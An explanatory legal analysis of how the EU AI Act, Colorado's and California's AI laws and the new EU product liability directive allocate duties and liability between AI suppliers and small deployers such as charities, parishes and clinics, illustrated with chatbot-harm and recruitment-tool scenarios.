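Deployers must disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-made images, sound or video that people could mistake for the real thing. If a European parish copied its priest's voice and face for an advice service, much as the pastor in Vallejo created an AI version of himself, it would have to say that the likeness was artificial. Deployers must also label AI-written text published to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. A parish newsletter would not need a label if the secretary checked it and the parish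 took editorial responsibility.

These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. Piñeiro (2026) reported in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* that the Commission published its guidelines on 20 July, so organisations had 13 days to read them beforehand.

Developers of general-purpose models have had their own duties since August 2025. They must give documentation to companies that build AI systems on their models, but a charity that subscribes to a finished chatbot has no right to it. The developer's disclosures about the model's weaknesses reach the charity only if the system provider passes them on. When the same company makes both the model and the system, the AI Office generally supervises it, while national authorities supervise the charity. A national authority that suspects such a company of breaking the rules can ask the AI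 Office to look into it, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers.

### AI literacy, small enterprises and fines

Every deployer, including the parish with a chatbot, has a duty to support its staff's AI literacy. The original Article 4 required organisations to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had a sufficient level of it. Since July 2026 they have had to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", taking account of what staff already know and whom the system will affect. The new text specifies that they do not have to guarantee any particular level. A short session on what the chatbot gets wrong would probably satisfy this duty, at least for a low-risk use.

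The European Parliament and Council made this change partly because the old duty burdened smaller enterprises. Small organisations can meet the new duty, and the Commission has to publish practical examples. However, a client has less assurance that the person checking a chatbot's answers understands it.

Most of the Act's concessions to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) help them as providers. An SME that makes a high-risk system can submit simpler technical documents and can usually set up its quality management more easily. If the AI Office sets up a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test products under supervision, the SME also gets priority access to it. SMEs that deploy AI systems get guidance and training materials, but Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, does not reduce these duties for smaller organisations.

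A charity may not count as an SME. The amended Act takes its definition from a 2003 Commission recommendation, under which an SME has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of no more than €50 million or assets of no more than €43 million. Most charities are well within those limits, but the recommendation covers only enterprises, which it defines as entities engaged in an economic activity, whatever their legal form. A charity that runs a fee-paying nursery probably qualifies, while a parish funded by its Sunday collection probably does not. There are arguments both ways for a free clinic with a public contract.

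This matters most for fines. Agent Liability EU, an online guide, puts the maximum fine for breaching Article 26 at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For SMEs, it is whichever is lower. The housing charity's maximum would be €12,000 if it counts as an SME and €15 million if it does not. Penalties have to be proportionate, so a regulator is unlikely to fine it millions, but the charities with the least commercial income are the most likely to face the higher maximum.

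The same ceilings apply to a supplier that wrongly refuses the help required by Article 25(2). The charity or a rejected applicant can complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85, which Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces. The authority must take complaints into account in its work. A fine would go to public funds, and compensation for the applicant depends on liability law.

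### The postponed dates

The 2026 amendments delayed the rules for uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, now apply from 2 August 2028. In December 2026, a charity that uses AI to rank applicants therefore has no duties yet under Articles 26 or 27, although data protection and discrimination law already apply to it.

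One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. A provider that follows an official European standard can presume that it meets the corresponding requirement, which is much easier than working out from the Act how accurate a system must be. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that only the standard on quality management had been published and that the rest were still in development. Small deployers have some reason to welcome the delay, because they depend on suppliers that know how to comply.

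Systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption also covers deployers. A charity using a recruitment tool first sold in 2026 would have no duties under Article 26 in 2028 unless the tool's design had changed significantly. As with Tessa, only the supplier can reliably know whether it has, so the charity may not find out that its duties have begun.

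### Criticism of the division and the case for it

CERRE, a European think tank on regulation, argues that the Act needs to cope better with systems that keep changing. Its *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) stresses how often AI systems change, and its *Rules for high-risk AI systems under the AI Act* calls for practical criteria, with examples, for when a modification or a change of purpose creates new duties. CERRE is particularly worried about health care and education, where unclear rules could discourage useful systems. It also wants clear rules on how companies in the supply chain cooperate and tell each other about modifications.

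Better criteria would help the housing charity's manager, as long as somebody showed them to her when she uploaded the CVs. Rules on notice would help more if they extended to deployers. NEDA would not have learned anything from an agreement between a model developer and a system provider.

Finch and Butt's objection about deployers' lack of access and Fink's about overseers taking the blame also apply to Article 26, though less strongly than they might. The article limits the duties on data and logs to what the deployer controls. The provider must still test the system and design it so that people can oversee it, and those duties remain even if a receptionist approves a bad list.

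The best argument for the Act's division of duties is that it assigns the work sensibly for purpose-built high-risk systems. The provider tests the product once for all its customers, and the customers do local tasks such as telling applicants about the system and taking complaints. The duties also bind organisations that have too little money to be deterred by the threat of a lawsuit.

There is also a fair case for the rule on changed purposes. A company that sells a writing assistant cannot test it for every use its customers might find, and making the company responsible for every use would raise the price for customers who only want help with letters. The customer chose the new use and could have chosen a product made for it.

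That defence is weakest for easily foreseeable uses. Suppliers know that people will ask a general assistant to compare CVs, and they could easily disclose what they already know about how it does this. It is reasonable for a supplier that has clearly ruled out recruitment to avoid the full duties of a provider. There is much less reason to let that supplier withhold known failures from a charity that uses the assistant for recruitment anyway, because the applicants had no say in what the supplier ruled out or what the charity did.

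The Act lists high-risk uses by type of decision, so it can miss chatbots, whose conversations with vulnerable people often involve no formal decision. Software that sorts applications for one part-time job will be subject to the full set of high-risk duties, while a helpline chatbot that talks to thousands of distressed people may face little more than a requirement to disclose that it is AI. Lawmakers had good reason to keep the list short, since most uses of AI by charities are harmless office work and requiring charities to assess them all would waste money that clients need. But a short list leaves people harmed by chatbot conversations to rely mainly on liability law.

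## How US states divide fault and exempt small deployers

The EU AI Act gives deployers of high-risk systems the same duties regardless of their size. In 2024 Colorado passed a law that excused deployers with fewer than 50 employees from its most technical duties, but the state postponed the law and never enforced it. The law that replaced it in May 2026 has no size exemption, but an exemption is less necessary because the new law drops most of those technical duties for every deployer. California's rules do not apply to most small organisations.

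### Colorado's first attempt

Colorado's 2024 Act, Senate Bill 24-205, dealt with "algorithmic discrimination", which occurs when an AI system unlawfully disadvantages people because of characteristics such as race, age or disability. Deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of such discrimination. They also had to run a risk-management programme and assess each system's impact every year.

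A deployer with fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees could skip the programme and the assessments if it did not train the system on its own data, kept to the uses the developer had disclosed, and showed the public any comparable impact assessment the developer had given it. It still had to take reasonable care, tell people about the system and let them appeal.

The last condition was a good idea because it treated the developer as the obvious party to write the assessment. But a charity could apparently claim the exemption even if the system's developer had written no assessment, and then nobody would have assessed the system.

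The 2026 Act omits the risk-management programmes, the impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Legislators introduced the bill on 1 May and finished work on it on 12 May, and only six House members voted against it (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). The ACLU of Colorado and a disability coalition, which speak for affected people, also testified in favour, according to the Colorado General Assembly's (2026) summary of the Senate hearing.

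### What a supplier must tell a deployer

The new Act applies to "consequential decisions" made on or after 1 January 2027. These are decisions about someone's access to education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care, or essential government services and benefits. An AI system is covered if its output is more than a trivial factor in such a decision and affects the outcome. A system that produces a ranking can therefore be covered even when a person makes the final choice. The Act's term "developer" includes companies that sell or license a system, so its meaning is closer to "supplier" than to "the company that trained the model".

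The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, enacted in 2026, requires the supplier to give each deployer a statement of the system's intended uses, known harmful uses, known limitations and categories of training data, along with instructions for using it, monitoring it and reviewing its output. The supplier must also provide whatever the deployer reasonably needs to explain decisions to the people affected. All this must be in a form "reasonably understandable to a deployer". A housing charity could argue that forty pages of error statistics do not meet this standard, though a supplier might reply that the test is what a typical customer understands.

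The supplier must also notify deployers of material updates, including changes to default settings that are likely to affect the system's output. It can rely on public release notes only if it tells each deployer about them directly. Cass's addition of generative AI to Tessa was a material update of this kind, but Tessa would not have been covered because it made no consequential decisions. The notice is due "within a reasonable time", which may be after the update, so a deployer could learn why the rankings had changed but might not have the chance to refuse the update.

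The larger weakness is that the Act requires suppliers to disclose only *known* limitations and does not require them to look for any. A supplier that has never tested its recruitment tool for bias has no known bias to disclose. The 2024 Act required deployers to carry out assessments that many could not have done, and the 2026 Act removed that requirement without transferring it to suppliers. Suppliers still have some reason to test because they can be sued for discrimination, but that incentive depends on somebody detecting the bias and suing.

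Information from the model developer can also fail to reach the system provider. The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (August 2026) would require a company that builds a covered product on another company's covered technology to obtain the upstream documents and pass them on. The EU gives ordinary deployers no right to receive these upstream documents. In Colorado, however, suppliers owe documents only for systems they marketed, configured, sold or licensed for consequential decisions, so a general-purpose model may come with no documents to pass on.

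### Explanations and human review

The deployer must first tell people that it uses the system, and a prominent public notice is enough. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to send them a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it, and to explain their rights. It must also offer a simple way to find out the system's name, version and developer, and what personal data the system used.

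The deployer owes these further details only "to the extent" that the supplier has provided the necessary information, which is a sensible concession to a charity that cannot find them out for itself. But the deployer must describe the system's role whether or not the supplier has helped. Under the stricter August draft, a deployer would break the law if it could not explain how the system influenced the decision or accurately give the main reasons. A charity could therefore breach the Act because its supplier had not provided the information, although the supplier would be in breach too. The safe course for a small deployer is to get a sample explanation before buying the system, and to choose another product if the supplier cannot produce one.

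Anyone who receives an adverse decision can also ask for "meaningful human review", which the deployer must provide as far as is commercially reasonable. The reviewer needs training, authority to change the decision, and enough information to understand the system's limits and the main factors behind its output. The reviewer must consider the original evidence and not default to the system's answer.

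Suppose the housing charity with 12 staff is in Colorado and uses a recruitment tool to choose ten of its 80 applicants for interview. It would owe each of the other 70 an explanation. If five of them asked for a review, somebody would have to read five applications properly, which the charity could easily do. The August draft would require, "whenever feasible", a reviewer who did not make the original decision and does not work under the person who did. In an organisation where everyone works under the director, a trustee could be the reviewer.

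Review on request should catch errors better than routine approval does, because the applicant can point to what the system got wrong. This gives the reviewer an independent reason to doubt the system's output, which people checking AI drafts often lack. But applicants will not request a review if they do not know that anything went wrong, and five separate reviews are unlikely to reveal that the tool marks down a whole group.

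The August draft would adjust this duty to the deployer's means. The deployer's "size and capacity" would be one of seven factors in deciding whether a review is commercially reasonable, along with the cost of the review and the harm the person has suffered. The deployer would have to prove its case with specific evidence. If the decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic need, the rules would presume that a review was reasonable unless it was technically or financially impossible or could not change the outcome.

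In one example in the draft, a landlord follows the system's advice and refuses to renew the lease of a tenant with a perfect record. The reviewer suspects a malfunction, which might call for an audit. A small landlord could not do one, but the draft requires a deployer that cannot correct the system to look at the tenant's evidence afresh, which ordinary staff can do.

### Relative fault in discrimination suits

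The Act gives individuals no new right to sue over a missing notice or a refused review. They can sue for discrimination under existing state law, and section 6-1-1707 sets out how a court should then divide responsibility between the deployer and the supplier.

The court must allocate fault between the supplier and the charity according to their relative fault. The section does not create joint and several liability beyond what existing law permits, so a rejected applicant may be unable to collect a bankrupt supplier's share from the charity.

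It is hard to predict how courts will set such percentages. An employer can be liable for a hiring practice that disproportionately excludes a group even if nobody intended this or was careless, and the Act does not explain how to compare fault in such a case. A court would give a small charity a low share of fault if it considered who could have discovered the bias, but might give it a high share if it considered who rejected the applicant. The first approach fits the economic arguments much better, and legislators could have settled the matter by listing access to the system and ability to test it among the relevant factors. The Act does require suppliers to keep version records and notices of updates for three years, which should help a court work out what changed and when.

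A supplier is liable under this section only if the deployer used the system in a way that the supplier intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. Because advertising a use is enough, a supplier that advertises an assistant to recruiters should find it difficult to avoid liability by excluding recruitment in its terms of service. But if the supplier has consistently ruled out recruitment and the charity uses the assistant for it anyway, the supplier owes nothing under this section. The charity is then liable for the whole award, and the applicant bears the loss if the charity cannot pay.

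The charity is still better off in one respect than it would be in the EU, because adapting a system purely for internal use does not make an organisation a developer in Colorado. The charity would therefore probably not have to do the supplier's paperwork as well.

The Act also voids certain indemnities, which are contract terms under which one party covers another's legal losses. A supplier cannot make a charity pay the damages for discrimination that resulted from the supplier's own acts. Holland & Knight (2026) advise an immediate review of AI contracts for this reason. The ban protects small deployers, who often have to accept the supplier's standard terms. It also prevents a supplier from promising to cover a charity's own share of the damages, although the charity may still insure against it.

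An exception lets a supplier that has met its disclosure duties enforce an indemnity if the deployer used the system for something the supplier did not provide for. A supplier that never offered its assistant for consequential decisions has no disclosure duties, so it can apparently rely on the exception without telling the deployer anything. A charity that ranks applicants with such an assistant could then have to cover the supplier's losses as well as its own.

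### Charities, congregations, clinics and chatbots

The exemption based on number of employees did not survive in the new Act, although some accounts say it did. Neither the definitions nor the sections on enforcement, liability and other legal obligations (6-1-1706 to the end) contain a threshold for staff or income.

The Act does not exempt charities either. It defines a deployer as "a person doing business in Colorado" that uses a covered system, but does not define "doing business". Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, concludes that the Act applies to nonprofits, as Colorado's privacy law does. The August draft supports this reading, because one of its examples is an organisation that gives grants to home buyers on low and middle incomes.

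Congregations have no exemption either, but it is less certain that a parish with no paid staff is doing business. A church that runs a school or employs an administrator would find it much harder to argue that it is not. The subject of the decision will usually matter more than whether the church is doing business. A church makes a consequential decision when it uses AI to select pupils for its school, but not when it uses AI to write a sermon. Many charitable decisions also fall outside the listed subjects. One example is a food bank's ranking of families for its own parcels, which the EU rules also leave out.

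The Act largely exempts health providers covered by HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, except when they make employment decisions. They must still give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, and explain the system's role if it helps decide who gets financial assistance. The liability section also still applies to them. The exemption extends to their "business associates", the companies that handle patient data for them. A clinic's AI supplier will often be a business associate, in which case it does not have to give the clinic the documents and update notices that it would have to give a housing charity.

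The exemption can also fail to cover the clinics with the least capacity. HIPAA covers a health provider only if it sends certain transactions, such as insurance claims, electronically. A free clinic that never bills anyone may therefore owe patients the full set of notices and reviews, while a hospital covered by HIPAA does not.

A chatbot is outside the Act if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its acceptable-use policy forbids such use. The supplier's policy therefore does not keep a chatbot outside the Act if a charity sets it up to decide who gets a tenancy.

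Colorado has a separate law for chatbots that talk to the public, also due to apply from 1 January 2027. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, operators must disclose that users are talking to AI and have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. The August draft describes an operator as someone who "develops and offers" the service, including by licensing it to a third party. Under that wording, the duties would fall on a company like Cass rather than on a charity that only put the chatbot on its website. The company should hold these duties because a suicide protocol has to be built into the software.

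### The lawsuit and the rules

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in April 2026 to block the 2024 Act. It argued that the Act would push developers to promote Colorado's views on subjects such as racial justice, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The US government joined the case on xAI's side. Both then agreed with Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, to ask for a pause, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports.

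The order of 27 April from the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) also covers any replacement law passed in the same session, which includes the 2026 Act. It bars the attorney general from enforcing the law over alleged violations up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI has 28 days after the final rules are adopted to make that request. If Weiser adopts them on the last permitted day, 1 January 2027, xAI will have until 29 January. The Act is therefore likely to take effect before the attorney general can enforce it. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) described enforcement as still suspended in October. The pause should not stop a rejected applicant from suing under existing discrimination law.

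Enforcement may be light even after the pause. Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure and review duties, and until 2030 he must usually allow 60 days to fix a breach if he thinks it can be fixed. For 2026–27 the legislature gave his department $46,190 to implement the Act, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra employee. A small deployer that makes an honest mistake therefore has little to fear, but the people it turned down cannot count on anyone checking that they received an explanation.

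Weiser's department revised the draft rules on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups asked for more time to comply. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, requested at least 12 months (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The department had offered only a non-binding promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations".

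Crenshaw also objected to a rule in the revised draft that would make deployers name every source of personal data and would presume that they know the sources their suppliers use. The Chamber was thinking of large companies with many suppliers, but its objection is even stronger for a charity that has one supplier and cannot make it answer. The presumption also fits badly with the Act, which limits this disclosure to what the supplier has provided.

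The Chamber's objection about human judgement is less convincing. Under the revised draft, a system's output is presumed to have influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw it and reached the same result. Crenshaw replied that a trained reviewer may agree with the system for independent reasons. That is true, but people in the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues followed biased recommendations most of the time, so the presumption is a reasonable starting point. A deployer can rebut it with evidence of independent review. The easiest way for a small charity to get that evidence is to have someone write down a view of each applicant before seeing the ranking.

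Consumer groups think the rules are too weak. The privacy organisation EPIC, with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, welcomed them as a step forward, but EPIC's lawyer Kara Williams testified that many of them "will allow deployers to continue to avoid responsibility". That worry is fair for a bank or a large landlord that could demand better information from its suppliers, but tighter rules for a small deployer would achieve little unless the supplier had to provide that information.

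### California's thresholds

California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027, but they apply only to businesses covered by the state's consumer privacy law. Zweifel-Keegan explains that a company is exempt if it falls below all three of that law's thresholds. These are about $28 million in annual revenue, personal information on 100,000 consumers or households a year, and more than half of revenue from selling or sharing personal information. The privacy law also defines a business as an organisation run for profit, which excludes most charities and congregations, whatever their size.

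For the organisations they do cover, the rules are more demanding than Colorado's in some ways. A business must generally let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it. But the rules cover a system only if it makes the decision without human involvement, so a company can avoid them by appointing a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, considers it with other relevant information and has authority to change the result. Colorado's broader test, which also covers systems that steer a human decision, is better because reviewers in experiments often accepted bad advice.

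### Whether to exempt small deployers

There is a good case for exempting small deployers from technical duties. A 12-person charity ordered to assess its recruitment tool for bias would have to pay a consultant, copy the supplier's brochure or give up the tool. Only hiring the consultant might protect an applicant. Crenshaw (2026) warned in an earlier submission, *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, that Colorado's rules could lead small businesses to abandon AI tools or leave the state. The Chamber has an interest in lighter rules, but small businesses could plausibly abandon a tool when compliance costs more than it saves.

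The argument against exempting small deployers is that a rejected applicant loses just as much whether the employer has 12 staff or 1,200. Small deployers can also affect many people in total. Suppose 500 employers use the same recruitment tool. The 450 smallest have 40 applicants a year each, and the other 50 have 400 each. Exempting the small employers would remove protection from 18,000 of the 38,000 applicants, or 47 per cent.

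Size is also a poor measure of capacity. A charity as large as NEDA missed the change in its chatbot, while a software company with ten employees could probably test a chatbot in an afternoon. The number of staff doesn't show how much harm a system could do either, since an office of three people might use one to sort thousands of applications for subsidised housing. Revenue has the same faults. A threshold based on the number of people affected would follow the risk more closely, but it would not identify who can test a system.

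Thresholds are at least easy to apply, because a manager can count employees. Under Colorado's draft, a small deployer would have to produce evidence that a review was beyond its means, and might not know until afterwards whether the attorney general agreed. That flexible approach suits human review, where the right amount of effort depends on the harm, but it would work badly for bias testing, because extra effort does not make up for having too few patients.

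An exemption is therefore easiest to justify when it covers only work the deployer cannot do, and applies only when the supplier has done that work and shared the results. Colorado's 2024 exemption fell short of this only because it referred to "any" assessment that existed instead of requiring one from the supplier. There is much less reason to exempt small deployers from the duties in the 2026 Act. A charity can put up a notice or reread an application without technical staff, and it can explain a rejection if its supplier has to tell it how the system reached the result.

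## Product liability for AI systems and their components

Neither the EU AI Act nor Colorado's law provides compensation for a patient injured by a chatbot. In the EU, the patient may soon be able to claim it under a new directive on product liability, which member states have to apply from 9 December 2026. The directive makes software suppliers pay for injuries caused by defects, even if the suppliers were careful. A small deployer that uses a system as supplied is unlikely to be liable under it, but one that puts its own name on a chatbot may have to pay for injuries caused by faults it could not have found. In the United States, product liability is mostly state law made by judges, who have only begun to decide whether AI is a product.

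### Who counts as a manufacturer

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) replaces 1985 rules under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. The new definition of a product includes software, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. A provider under the EU AI Act counts as a manufacturer, as does an organisation that has a product designed for it or presents itself as the manufacturer by putting its name or trademark on the product.

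The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product. Components can be intangible, so the language model inside a chatbot should qualify. The model's developer can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the chatbot's design or from the system provider's instructions.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others also becomes a manufacturer. Where product-safety law does not define "substantial", the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's original risk assessment did not foresee, and it must also create a new hazard, change an existing one or raise the level of risk. Telling an appointments chatbot to give advice about medicines probably meets both conditions, while rewriting its greeting meets neither.

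A clinic that uses a chatbot as supplied is not its manufacturer. In a 2011 case about a boy burned by a heated mattress during surgery in Besançon, the EU's Court of Justice held that the old product liability directive did not cover a hospital that had merely used the mattress, although French law could still make the hospital liable. A patient can likewise sue a clinic under national law, for instance for its own carelessness.

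The directive covers only products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, but this includes products supplied for free. A company in Cass's position would therefore be a manufacturer even though NEDA paid nothing for Tessa. Public funding does not exempt a product either, because the recitals give products made for a publicly funded service as an example of commercial supply. A parish that pays for its chatbot from church collections is more likely to fall outside the rules. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for defects in the software.

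### What makes an AI system defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court has to consider how the manufacturer presented the product, how people could be expected to use or misuse it, whether it can keep learning, and what its intended users need. Users' needs would matter for a chatbot like Tessa, because people at risk of an eating disorder can expect more caution about calorie targets than the users of a recipe app.

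Disclaimers like the ones on Tessa's answers are not enough, because under the directive a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

A single wrong answer doesn't prove a defect, since nobody can reasonably expect a chatbot never to make a mistake. Courts will have to decide how frequent and how serious the mistakes must be. By Cass's count, about one in a thousand of Tessa's messages was harmful. Most people would tolerate that rate of mistakes in answers about opening hours but not in answers about drug doses. Releasing an improved version does not in itself prove that the earlier one was defective, so a supplier can fix a fault without automatically conceding the claim.

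It is harder to say whether a chatbot's advice is part of a product. According to the recitals, information is not a product, and the rules do not apply to the contents of an e-book. The Court of Justice had already taken this view in 2021, in a case about an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the columnist meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product.

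A supplier could argue that a chatbot's bad advice is information too. The injured person would reply that the software composed the advice while it was running, and that the recitals make a manufacturer liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. That argument is persuasive for generative AI but weaker for a scripted chatbot, whose responses somebody wrote in advance, much like a newspaper column. So the original Tessa, which praised a user for typing "Don't eat", might have been harder to sue over than the version that replaced it. The Court of Justice will probably have to settle the point.

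### Updates and undiscovered faults

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. The directive removes this defence when the defect comes from an update within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, directly or through somebody else. This covers almost every chatbot that runs on a supplier's servers.

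A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while it controlled the product. The manufacturer's own knowledge is irrelevant, so a supplier gains nothing by not looking for faults, though it might under Colorado's law. It would be hard to argue that Tessa's fault was undiscoverable, because one user found it in 35 minutes. Finland excludes this defence altogether, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a review by the international law firm Reed Smith.

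The new rules apply to products put on the market after 8 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) brought this date forward by one day. Older products stay under the old rules unless they are substantially modified, and a software update can be enough. A substantially modified product counts as new from the day of the modification. If a supplier adds generative AI in 2027 to a scripted chatbot from 2025, the chatbot will probably come under the new directive.

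An injured person has three years to sue after learning of the injury, the defect and who is responsible. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A substantial modification to the product restarts the ten-year period.

### Disclosure of evidence and eased proof

The injured person still has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. Most claims about AI would fail if patients had to do this without help, because the supplier holds nearly all the evidence.

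A patient who can make a plausible case, perhaps with a screenshot of the chatbot's advice and a doctor's letter, can ask the court to make the supplier disclose relevant evidence, which might include test results, complaints and the chatbot's update history. The court can order the supplier to present this evidence in an understandable form and to compile new documents from its records. It must also protect trade secrets and keep the request proportionate. If the supplier fails to disclose the required evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

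The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The court presumes that an established defect caused the injury if defects of that kind typically cause such injuries.

If a patient has the records but still faces excessive difficulties in proving her case because the technology is so complex, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, as long as she shows that what she alleges is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI system works, or why that makes her case difficult to prove. The supplier can rebut any of these presumptions. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) note that Finland and Sweden dropped the word "excessive" from their draft laws, which could make the presumption easier to obtain there. The directive generally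 forbids national rules that are stricter or more lenient, so the change may not survive a legal challenge.

These rules help the deployer much less. They give rights to the person claiming compensation for a defective product and, to a lesser extent, to the defendant in that claim. A clinic facing a claim about its own carelessness cannot use them to obtain the supplier's update history, and has to rely on its contract or national court procedure.

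### Shared liability, distributors and online platforms

When several parties are liable under the directive, the injured person can collect the whole sum from any of them. Suppliers cannot limit this right in their contracts. A supplier also can't pay the patient less because somebody else contributed to the harm, for example if the clinic ignored a complaint. A court may reduce the sum only if the patient was at fault.

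Whoever pays can then try to recover from the other liable parties under national law. The directive lets a small software company protect itself if the manufacturer that uses its component agrees not to seek recovery from it. The directive gives no comparable protection to a small clinic that has become a manufacturer.

If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If neither exists, she can sue a fulfilment company, which handles tasks such as warehousing and dispatch. If she cannot identify any liable company in the EU, she can ask a distributor to name one, or to name the distributor it bought from. A distributor that fails to do so within a month is liable itself.

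The same one-month rule applies to an online platform through which consumers buy from traders if it presented the product in a way that would lead an average consumer to think that the platform, or a trader under its control, was supplying it. A platform that makes or imports the product is liable as its manufacturer or importer. A platform that only brings buyer and seller together is not liable under the directive.

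Charities and clinics are not consumers, so this rule will seldom affect the services they get AI from. If a charity builds its chatbot on a company's online service, the company is more likely to be liable as a manufacturer, because its own software is a product or component.

The rule for distributors could matter more, because a clinic that gives patients access to a chatbot may count as a distributor. If the supplier is in Munich, the clinic can simply give the patient the supplier's name. If the supplier is in Texas and has no importer or representative in the EU, the clinic may have nobody to name and could owe the full amount. The clinic could reply that it supplies health care rather than software, as the hospital in Besançon did, but patients operate the chatbot themselves, unlike the mattress in that case. A small deployer can avoid the problem by asking, before it signs up, which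 company in the EU is responsible for the product.

### A clinic's chatbot after a faulty update

Suppose that in 2028 a small German clinic offers its patients a chatbot that answers questions about appointments and medicines. The supplier installs an update overnight. The next day the chatbot tells a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, that she can safely take ibuprofen for her back pain. The combination causes internal bleeding, and her losses come to €60,000.

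If the clinic used the chatbot as supplied, the supplier owes her the €60,000 and the clinic owes nothing as a manufacturer. The supplier controlled the update, so it can't avoid liability by arguing that the chatbot was safe when the clinic first got it. If the update installed a new language model that was itself defective, she can also sue the model developer.

Now suppose the supplier sold the chatbot only for appointments, and the chatbot passed questions about medicines to a nurse until the clinic's manager typed in an instruction to answer them. The instruction is probably a substantial modification, but it makes the clinic a manufacturer only if the change was outside the supplier's control. If the supplier used its setup guide to invite clinics to add such instructions, it authorised the change and remains responsible. If the supplier forbade medical advice, the clinic is probably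 a manufacturer.

The position is uncertain when a supplier provides a box for extra instructions but no guidance on what to put in it. According to the recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to the addition of a component merely by making it possible or failing to forbid it. A court might apply the same reasoning to instructions, although a supplier that provides the box can easily foresee that customers will type in it.

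A clinic that has become a manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that the defect lay in a part of the product its change did not affect. It could not do so here, because a nurse would have answered the question if the manager had not changed the chatbot. If the manager had only added instructions about vaccinations, the clinic would have a good defence to a claim about ibuprofen. But it would have to prove that its instructions had no effect on the faulty answer, and without technical staff it would need an expert and the supplier's records.

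Putting the clinic's name on the chatbot is riskier still, because the clinic could become liable without making any technical change. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that Philips could be liable for a coffee machine made by its subsidiary just because Philips had let its name appear on the machine. If the clinic calls the chatbot "Ask Elm Street Clinic", it could therefore be liable for the overnight update. Like NEDA, it might object that it never agreed to that update. But a manufacturer has control if it consents to somebody else's updates, and a contract that gives the supplier a general right to upgrade the chatbot would probably count as consent.

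| What the clinic did | Is it a manufacturer? | Who owes the patient €60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Used the chatbot as supplied, or changed only its greeting | No | The supplier, and the model developer if its model was defective |
| Added medical advice, as the supplier's guide suggested | Probably not | The supplier, and the model developer if its model was defective |
| Added medical advice that the supplier had forbidden | Probably | The clinic, and perhaps the supplier |
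| Put its own name on an otherwise unchanged chatbot | Probably | The clinic or the supplier, at the patient's choice |

If the patient collects the money from the clinic, the clinic can seek it from the supplier. The directive protects only the patient from limits on liability, so the contract between the clinic and the supplier may still limit what the supplier owes the clinic. If the supplier's terms limit its liability to a year's fees of €1,200, and German law upholds the limit, the clinic will bear the remaining €58,800.

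The rule about names makes sense for a company like Philips, which can inspect the factory and negotiate with whoever runs it, but a clinic can do neither. The rule does help patients when the chatbot's supplier has gone bankrupt, as long as the clinic has insurance or savings. If a clinic adds its own name to the chatbot, a contract can leave the provider's duties under the EU AI Act with the supplier, but no contract can stop a patient from claiming against the clinic under the directive. The clinic should therefore leave the supplier's name on the chatbot and use its own only on the rest of the website.

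### Harms outside the directive

Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a clinic cannot use it to recover its own losses from a bad update. Individuals can claim for death, physical injury, and psychological harm that a doctor recognises and certifies. They can also claim for damage to property, unless it is used only for work, and for lost or corrupted data, unless the data is used for work. A person could claim if a chatbot caused their eating disorder to return, but not if it merely upset them.

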